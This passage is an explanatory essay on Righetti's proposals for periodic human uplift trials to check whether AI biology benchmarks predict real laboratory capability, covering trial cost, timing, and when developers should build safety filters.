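In his proposals for METR, Righetti accepts that a company can't run a large trial before every release. He suggests running one about every six months, with several companies' models, to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do in the laboratory. Developers would continue to rely on benchmarks between trials. Ho and Berg had suggested the same interval in 2025.

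Righetti sees the shortage of people who can organise trials as a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost about as much as a leading benchmark. Benchmarks can be reused, but models beat most of them within months. Companies could share the cost of trials, or government institutes could run them.

Trials of the size he helped to run would often be too small, though. At the same cost per participant, a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost roughly $6 million and require more staff, who are already scarce. Easier tasks would give more precise results with fewer participants, but would be less like the work that worries developers.

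The results would also arrive late, since Active Site published its findings six months after its last session. A regular series would therefore be useful mainly for comparing several rounds. If benchmark scores rose sharply but novices did no better in the laboratory, developers would have good reason to give those scores less weight.

Righetti calls trials "first among equals", meaning they deserve special weight but shouldn't settle the matter alone. A trial measures both what a model can do and how well the participants use it, so it may understate what people will achieve after months of practice or with better tools. He also thinks the Active Site result suggests the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. In its February 2026 chapters on known weapons, which don't cite the trial, Anthropic seems to give it less weight than he would.

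His advice on safeguards is closer to what the companies did. He distinguishes between when a developer should start building safeguards and when they have to work reliably. Filters can take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will be too late. He also expects early use to make filters more precise. The update to Fable 5 supports this, but practice doesn't guarantee improvement. False alarms rose sharply from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, after Anthropic had been running its filters for about a year.

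The schedule depends on being able to tighten safeguards after a release. Righetti excludes models that a company can't withdraw and cases where the danger between trials would be intolerable. An open-weight model like gpt-oss would need its trial before release. When OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, the Active Site participants had more than two weeks of laboratory work left, and gpt-oss wasn't among the models they had started with.
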